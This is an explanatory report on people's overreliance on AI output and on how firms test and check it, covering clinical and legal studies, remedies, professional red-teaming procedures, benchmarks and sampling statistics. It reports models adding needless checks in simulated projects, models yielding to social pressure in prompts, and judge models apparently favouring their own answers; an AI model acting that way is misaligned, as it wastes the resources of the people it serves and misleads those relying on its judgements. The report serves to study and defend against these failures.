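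*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may fall back on a model's output when a task demands too much of their limited time or attention. They also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

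Many people say they don't check model output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a KPMG and University of Melbourne study in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it. It also cites an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. In the paper's own survey of 192 people, about 11% said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly.

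People may skip checking a model's output even when they distrust the model. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* and found that some kept using models they distrusted, partly because stopping would mean falling behind their colleagues. Their institutions didn't recognise the extra work of checking.

### Professionals who were given wrong answers

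The most informative trials have tested physicians. In one, conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left all six unaltered for the rest.

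*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group didn't get, and the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is, because wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy below its baseline.

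Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors a model made on its own, not planted ones. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer, and could change their own answers.

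With the system's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the system was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were much more likely to keep it if they saw no support for the system's answer in its citations. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 such decisions (92%), compared with 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one source seemed to support the wrong one.

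These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random. Wrong answers with plausible sources may have come from harder questions, which physicians would have been less sure about anyway. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that other research has found that sources help people reject wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because a source helps readers who notice that it doesn't support the claim and misleads those who don't.

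Experience gives some protection against a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong, while accuracy among very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions actually came from the researchers, and the first ten were always correct, which probably encouraged trust.

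The best-known experiment on consultants tested GPT-4 in 2023 with more than 750 BCG consultants. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and other academics helped design it. On a creative task, about 90% of those with GPT-4 did better than they would have without it. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 performed 23% worse than those without it, according to BCG Henderson Institute. Current models might well solve that problem, so the 23% figure is mainly of historical interest.

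There seems to be no comparable trial of lawyers, but interviews with public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) suggest which errors they would miss. Some said misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One had asked the AI tools of two legal databases about insanity defences. The answers sounded sensible and cited real cases, but the defender found only by reading the cases that they did not contain the principles attributed to them.

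### Documents, passages or explanations?

A reader who wants to check an answer against a document can open the whole document, look at passages software has picked out, or read a model's explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in a study of 162 members of the public in the United States, with 54 people using each method.

Participants judged 15 answers about three popular science articles. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what threatened an animal, and on average 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third had an explanation from a small model, GPT-OSS 20B.

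| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Both the second and third rows include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other removes them. If *d* is the detection rate, then

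correct judgements − answers accepted = 0.3 × d − 0.3 × (1 − d)

For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a *d* of about 41%.

People who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers. About 21% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for people who read the full article and 9% for people who read the passages. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so a manager who compared only those figures might miss this problem and choose the explanations because they are quickest.

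The passages were a good compromise for simple facts. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with explanations and somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though the second difference may be due to chance. A passage leaves out anything elsewhere in the document that adds to it or contradicts it.

The explanations were at an unfair disadvantage because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite this instruction. A stronger model asked an open question might have caught more errors. Still, many users do something similar when they ask a model to explain an answer it has just given.

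In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition-style maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the working helped.

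For a larger comparison, they used language models as the readers and devised a score that blind acceptance can't inflate. It sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. It then averages the accuracy of readers who saw the justification, giving each group equal weight:

score = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) / 4

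Someone who accepts every answer judges all the answers correctly in two groups and none in the other two, so they score 50%, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because readers found their wrong answers harder to recognise as wrong. Training on people's preferences had a similar effect in one small model. Readers with the justification caught about 72% of a group of hard-to-spot errors in school maths before the training and about 60% after it. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but readers may be less able to spot them.

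Changing the style of the justifications didn't help people catch errors, and neither did wording that matched the model's confidence. Two methods that added information did help. For maths, a model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to reveal any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewrite included the results of an outside fact-check. A reader can get much the same benefit by asking the model for the passage that supports a claim instead of a longer argument for it.

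### Which remedies work?

**Forming a view first.** People who have already written down a diagnosis or an estimate can compare it with the model's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that making people commit to an answer before they see a recommendation reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in giving one's own view first among 70 physicians who worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who gave their own view first averaged 82%, and those who saw the model's view first averaged 85%. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The group that saw the model's view first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by about 9 points. The researchers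 planted no errors and the model's advice was mostly good, so the trial did not measure how well physicians resist bad advice.

The procedure also had an avoidable flaw, because clinicians who went first pasted their own diagnoses into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the model went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern. It is safer for users who go first to write down their view where the model can't see it.

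**Forced pauses.** Some software makes users answer a question before they can accept a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The software showed them the model's plan for the work, then asked one group to identify the plan's hidden assumptions and another to say what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both questions and a fourth answered neither.

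The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work feel harder. However, its advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" question, so the experiment doesn't show that it works better than no question. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which suggests that staff preference is a poor guide to choosing a safeguard. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of the three kinds of forced pause reduced bias from AI recommendations.

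**Highlighted uncertainty.** Marking the doubtful parts of an answer should direct attention to them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw the uncertain words marked in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

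None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw marked words agreed with the model more often, and people who saw scores for each step made fewer web searches and opened fewer source links. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they measured uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. A likely danger, according to *SpanUQ* (2026), is that readers will assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the error will be left unmarked.

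**Warnings.** A general warning that the model can make mistakes seems to do little. In the 2023 consultant experiment, participants who had received one still did not challenge GPT-4's output. Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice. This rating was the average of ratings by three models from different families.

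Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light. It may also overstate how well the method works, because other models are less likely to share an error that researchers inserted than one that ChatGPT makes by itself.

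**Training.** The physicians in both trials with planted errors had taken AI training, and many still followed wrong advice. Because all of them had been trained, neither trial measured how much the training helped. Teaching people to find a source and compare it with a claim may help more than telling them to be careful, but these trials didn't test that.

Aviation and medicine have long used checklists, but there is little direct evidence on checklists for language-model output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study that offers some hints about what to put on one. Its 77 participants worked with a model that gave out planted misinformation. The least reliant participants read the task carefully and searched the material in detail. The most reliant often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading, and accepted false information even after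 hesitating.

A checklist could therefore ask the reviewer to read the request before the answer, and to look up anything that caused even brief doubt. Items that ask for a written entry are also better than items that ask for a tick. For example, a reviewer has to open the lease to fill in "Page of the lease that gives the notice period", but could tick "Notice period checked" without opening it.

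### When there is too much to review

Every remedy takes time, and models can produce work faster than people can read it. The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

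Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed in character as well as volume:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
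| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the share of changes that no person reviewed roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%. The total number of changes also tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold.

Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, which should have led developers to undo more changes.

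The stable share of reverted changes is much weaker evidence about whether review still catches errors. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Many faults never lead to a reversal, such as a security hole that nobody has found or code that will be hard to modify next year. Reversals per developer also rose by about 40%, even though the share was stable. The share may have stayed stable because automated review is good, because human review had never caught much, or because many defects have not yet been found. To distinguish these explanations, the company could plant known defects in some changes and count how many the reviewers find.

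Open-source projects show a milder pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so the difference may reflect the habits of a few heavy users.

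### When the model is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who knows less than the model may not improve on its answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the model, while the model alone scored 87%. The model alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians who used it, but the trial showed no sign that adding a clinician improved on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes earlier GPT-4 trials with a similar result.

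Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and a reviewer working alone would be right on 750, and that their errors are independent. The model is right and the reviewer wrong on

0.90 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 225 questions

The reviewer is right and the model wrong on

0.10 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 75 questions

A reviewer who overrules the model at every disagreement would correct 75 wrong answers but make 225 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 90% to 75%. Accepting every answer would leave all 100 errors in place. The reviewer does better by looking for evidence that could settle each disagreement.

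Looking up evidence often requires less skill than producing the answer. The participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues were not scientists, but with the article or its key passages in front of them they caught roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers. A junior accountant who reviews a model's advice on a complex tax question can likewise make several useful checks:

- Compare the facts in the advice with the client's file. The model may have assumed that the client lives in the country, or may never have received last year's return.
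- Look up the cited rules, recalculate the totals and test the answer by changing a decisive fact, as with any other answer.
- Ask whether the advice answers the client's question and suits the client's plans, which the accountant may know better than the model does.

These checks can still miss a misreading of the law if the cited rule is real and every number is right. The accountant can ask the model to identify the interpretation the result depends on, then ask a tax specialist to check it. This costs much less than having the specialist review the whole memo, but it relies on the model and the accountant to pick out the right interpretation.

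## How do you red-team a model for a particular kind of professional work?

The checks described so far apply to an answer someone already has. A firm red-teams a model earlier, when deciding whether to use it for a kind of task, by deliberately searching for the inputs and conditions under which it fails. The term comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. AI developers often use it for attempts to make a model produce harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. When professionals red-team a model for their own work, they make legitimate requests and look for unsound work, such as a contract review that misses a deadline.

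### The procedure, with an example

1. Define what counts as a serious failure.
2. Have experts write cases with known answers.
3. Add difficult variants of each case.
4. Run every version several times, each time in a new conversation.
5. Have people grade the answers against a written rubric, without knowing which model or prompt produced them.
6. Change the process to prevent the failures.
7. Retest on new cases.

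Suppose a company's legal department wants a model to read supplier contracts and report the last day the company can stop each one from renewing automatically. Before testing the model, the department decides which mistakes would be serious, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. A date later than the real deadline is a serious mistake because the company could end up paying for another year. Giving a definite date when the documents don't settle the question is also serious. A date one week too early is a minor error.

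The department's lawyers then choose ten contracts and work out each deadline without a model. Real work is a good source of cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of medical advice from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They altered details to protect the patients, and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations.

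One of the ten contracts ends on 30 June 2027. It renews for a year, at a cost of €120,000, unless the company gives notice at least 90 days before that date, so the deadline is 1 April. The lawyers write six difficult variants:

| Variant | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The request says the contract simply expires on 30 June, and asks what the company must return to the supplier | It renews unless the company gives notice by 1 April |
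| Missing document | The contract says the notice period is in Schedule 2, which is not in the file | Ask for Schedule 2 and give no date |
| Conflicting sources | An unsigned summary gives the notice period as 60 days | 1 April, with a warning about the summary |
| Outdated rule | The original contract says 60 days, but a signed amendment says 90 | 1 April, not 1 May |
| Irrelevant but tempting fact | Another clause allows termination for serious breach on 30 days' notice | 1 April |
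| Client who wants one answer | The finance director has promised the board a decision in May, and the request asks for confirmation that this is in time | No, the deadline is 1 April |

The last variant resembles an example in *The PIEE Cycle*, a framework for red teaming in medicine. In the example, a surgeon tells the model that a patient with poorly controlled diabetes seems fit for surgery that day, then asks for its recommendation. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study of 20 models in which social pressure in the prompt raised the share of harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%.

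Variants can also change details that should make no difference. For each case, Wu and colleagues had a model suggest 20 changes, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Specialists then picked ten that should not affect the recommendations. Every model tested did worse on the altered cases.

The department runs all seven versions of each contract three times, which gives 210 answers. It uses the same product and settings that its staff will use later, because these can affect the result. Medical AI products scored lower when Wu and colleagues entered cases by hand than when the cases went through an automated connection, although the two sets of tests ran on different dates.

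The rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how serious each mistake is. For the contract above, it might require the answer to mention the automatic renewal, give the right date, cite the clause and report any conflict between documents. Two lawyers grade each answer separately, and a third helps to settle disagreements. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* describes a study that graded a model's responses in much the same way. The researchers wrote 80 short cases and worded each one as a patient, a general physician and a specialist might. Two surgeons scored all 240 responses on a scale fixed in advance, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The patient's wording led to the most safety-critical errors, so a test should include requests worded as each kind of user would word them.

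Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake. An answer that meets three of the four requirements but gives the wrong date would score 75%. One legal benchmark listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The department could likewise give no credit to an answer with a late date.

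Suppose the model has no serious failures in 30 answers about the unaltered contracts, but has 11 on the versions with a missing schedule, because it fills the gap with a typical notice period. The department then has the model start by listing every document the contract mentions, and an assistant confirms that each one is in the file. Contracts with missing documents go to a lawyer.

The retest needs ten new contracts, because a change that works on the first ten may work only on those. Wu and colleagues kept some cases private for a similar reason. When they deliberately let two models memorise the public cases, the models scored nearly perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. The retest should also include complete contracts, since a model that looks for missing documents may start to report documents that aren't missing.

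### What exercises in medicine found

The most detailed published exercises come from medicine. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work and put each one to four versions of ChatGPT. Six medically trained reviewers examined the 1,504 responses. About 20% were inappropriate, and roughly half of those contained factual errors. Others revealed private information, relied on stereotypes or could have led to harm. Many of the errors were subtle and took a long time to verify.

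In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 patient questions to four chatbots. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The models tested here and in Chang and colleagues' exercise date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

Wu and colleagues' test is larger and includes newer models. It has 100 cases and 1,000 variants, and 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action, and wrongly recommending it or failing to recommend it counted as a severe error only if all three agreed. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice exactly. Doing nothing would have carried that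 risk in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Graders told to mark only false statements would miss these, which is a strong reason to list the required content in the rubric. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

These failure rates can't be ranked against one another because the teams used different cases and definitions of failure. They are more useful for deciding what to test. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records, for example, could look at the errors Chang and colleagues describe. One model wrote that a patient had never been pregnant, although the notes mentioned a caesarean section. The hospital could write several test cases in which the summary depends on a fact the notes only imply.

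### Benchmarks of professional work

Firms can also consult benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The best-known one for professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work in 44 occupations. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

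The usual GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its newer GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out.

Some of the work counted in a score of 84.9% could still be wrong, because the model and the human could have made the same mistake. Some of the other 15.1% may also be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate work by the older GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In nearly half of the ratings, the experts called the model's work "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% they called it better than the human's. They called it unfit for use in about 26%, and in 3% they said it would be catastrophic, for instance because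 it gave a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 beat the human in 39% of comparisons, catastrophic work would make up less than 2% of its output on these tasks.

Scores on other benchmarks of professional work differ widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The best model scores only 12% on GDPx, which also includes law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* page lists 206 tasks in 11 fields. A benchmark's scores depend heavily on how hard its tasks are and how it awards credit, so a law firm can't use either figure to predict what share of its own contracts a model will review correctly.

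Artificial Analysis uses the GDPval tasks to rate models relative to one another. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margin of error was about 26 points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance. A firm could reasonably shortlist all three, but the ratings don't measure how often any of them produces acceptable work.

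The tasks in a benchmark may also be tidier than the firm's own. GDPval gives the model full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also leaves out work that requires confidential personal information, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues.

Surge AI tried to include this sort of difficulty in *DAYJOB* (2026), which has 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, a client who moved out of her home in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax, she must have lived there for long enough in the years before the sale, and an AI agent correctly answered that she would pass this test on either date. But the agent didn't mention that she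 would stop passing it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. A firm that wants this kind of warning has to put it in the rubric, because a rubric that covered only the client's question would mark this answer correct.

Benchmark gains are only loosely related to how much people use a model at work. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar compared gains on GDPval with growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34. Use doesn't measure accuracy either, so the firm still needs its own test.

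### How far graders agree

In GDPval, two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%, so 71% is only moderate agreement. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because judge models tend to favour their own answers.

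Graders agree more when the questions are narrower. In Wu and colleagues' test, graders decided whether an answer included specific actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. Physicians' agreement with one another, measured with kappa to allow for chance, was 0.78, and the automatic grader's agreement with them was 0.80. GDPval's 71% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.4 at most. The tasks differ in other ways too, but graders can more easily agree on "Does the answer give 1 April?" than on "Which of these two reports is better?"

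A firm should check an automatic grader against its own experts and not just against other models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three smaller models agreed on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons, but they could have agreed on wrong verdicts. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that human reviewers found clinical failures that automatic grading could not reliably detect, particularly when fluent writing hid a missing safety step. It also recommends judging a model by its worst failures and the variation in its results, because some models with good averages were unstable in the situations that mattered most for safety.

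### From test results to an error rate

Difficult cases show how a model fails, but not how often it will fail in everyday work. The legal department's model failed in 11 of 30 answers (37%) about contracts with a missing schedule. Most of the company's contracts have all their schedules, so that rate doesn't apply to its contracts as a whole.

Developers make the same distinction when they test for harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests with challenging and representative prompts and warns that error rates on the deliberately difficult set do not represent average use.

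The department needs a random sample to estimate the everyday rate. It could number last year's contracts, have a computer pick 100, and ask its lawyers to work out the deadlines. Using real cases is not enough if they aren't chosen at random. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs from a system used in real clinics and judged 4.2% of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. But all 1,000 came from cases in which the system had raised a red alert, so the rate for its other outputs could be higher or lower.

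Suppose the model makes no serious errors on the 100 random contracts. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
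|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The model made no errors on the 100 contracts, but its error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 15 wrong deadlines a year in a department that handles 500 contracts. If the model had failed on two of the 100, the rate could be as high as about 6%.

Running the same 20 contracts five times each does not count as 100 cases, because the repeated runs give no information about contracts outside the 20. The bound on the error rate also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, the bound for 100 cases with no failures found rises to about 3.7%.

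A random sample can also miss rare problems. If 2% of the company's contracts are missing a schedule, a sample of 100 will contain about two. The department therefore needs both tests and should report their results separately.

The bound applies only to the model and the kind of work that the department tested. Newer models can fail on cases that older ones handled well. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, the share of inappropriate responses fell from 25.8% with GPT-3.5 to 16.5% with GPT-4. Yet at least one newer version responded inappropriately to 81 (29%) of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each version answered each prompt only once.

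The department should record which version of the model it tested, and rerun its difficult cases whenever the model or the department's instructions change. It also needs a new random sample before it can quote an error rate for the updated system. The same applies if the work changes, for instance if the company starts receiving supplier contracts in another language.

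## How much checking is enough, and who answers for the result?

A firm that has tested a model on a particular kind of work knows roughly how often it makes mistakes. The firm still has to decide which answers to check and how thoroughly, because nobody has time to run every check on every claim.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if

p × d × L > C

Here *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the cost of an uncaught error and *C* is the cost of the check.

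Suppose a figure in a report has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 90% of such errors, and an uncaught error would cost $5,000. The check is worth

2% × 90% × $5,000 = $90

If the first check takes 20 minutes at $200 an hour, it costs about $67, so it is worth doing. A second, equally good check is worth only about $9, because the chance of an error is by then about 0.2%. The second check would be worth doing only if an error cost more than about $37,000, or even more if the second check tends to miss the same errors as the first.

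All four inputs are uncertain:

- The chance of an error. At 1% instead of 2%, the check is worth $45 and no longer pays. Few firms know their error rate that precisely, since even 100 test cases without a failure are compatible with a rate of about 3%.
- The detection rate. It is easy to guess too high. In Song's experiment with planted errors, fresh-session reviews found 48% of wrong facts and numbers, which would make this check worth $48.
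- The cost of an uncaught error. This can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For false AI citations alone, US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026) lists penalties from $500 to $31,000, and those don't include the cost of losing a client.
- The cost of the check. This is the easiest to measure, but it should include false alarms. If the check flags 10% of correct figures and each flag takes 15 minutes to resolve, that adds about $5 per figure.

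The rule is therefore better for sorting items than for settling close cases. If the benefit is ten times the cost, most mistakes in the inputs won't change the decision. If the benefit is only a third higher than the cost, as here, either choice is defensible.

A check is useful only if its result could change what someone does. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models avoid checks that aren't worth running. They wrote 324 simulated projects in which a model had to decide whether to rely on a partner's work, test it or pay for a safeguard. The instructions gave the probabilities and costs. In one project, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced expected later losses by 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. In 15 of the 17 projects where no available test could reduce later costs, Claude Sonnet 5 still ran one.

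Models also skipped some tests that were worth buying. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at every stage in 97% of projects. But real work rarely comes with stated probabilities and costs, so it seems safer for a person to decide how much checking to do.

### What to check in full and what to sample

Someone should check every critical item, meaning one where an error would change the conclusion, hurt somebody or be hard to undo. Examples are a filing deadline, a drug dose and the case on which a legal argument rests. For the rest, checking a random sample is often enough.

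The amount of checking should also depend on how well the tool performs the task. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) recommends checking every reference a chatbot produces from memory, but only 25% of the facts a research tool extracts from papers it has been given. The sample should be stratified, with some items of each kind. Gogovi relies on error rates from earlier studies, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact rates.

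Checking a fixed percentage of the facts can be misleading, because the number of items in a sample matters more than their share of the total. A quarter of 40 facts is ten. If nine of the 40 were wrong, a random sample of ten would miss all nine about 5% of the time, so finding no errors is compatible with an error rate above 20%. A quarter of 400 facts is 100, a much more informative sample.

A computer should pick the sample after the work is finished, so that neither the author nor the reviewer can influence the choice. Reviewers who check only what looks suspicious will miss errors that look normal. In the case before the US District Court for the District of Kansas, the local lawyer read two briefs on the day they were due and checked none of the citations, because none drew his attention. One brief contained eleven misstatements of legal authority. The lawyer had noticed and corrected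 an incomplete citation in an earlier filing, but a complete citation to a nonexistent case did not look wrong to him.

When a firm checks some groups more heavily than others, it has to allow for this in its error rate. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers in a month. The firm checks all 50 critical ones and finds five errors, then checks a random 95 of the other 950 and finds two. Each answer in the sample represents ten routine answers, so the estimated total is

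5 + 2 × 10 = 25 errors, or 2.5%

Dividing the seven errors found by the 145 answers checked would give 4.8%, almost twice as much. Checking only a sample also leaves 18 of the estimated 20 errors in routine answers uncorrected. If the firm can't accept that, it has to check every routine answer.

### How many errors are left?

Two people who review the same document separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that this reviewer finds about half of all errors. If 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20:

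12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four are left. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, which would leave 17 unfound, but there were actually 65.

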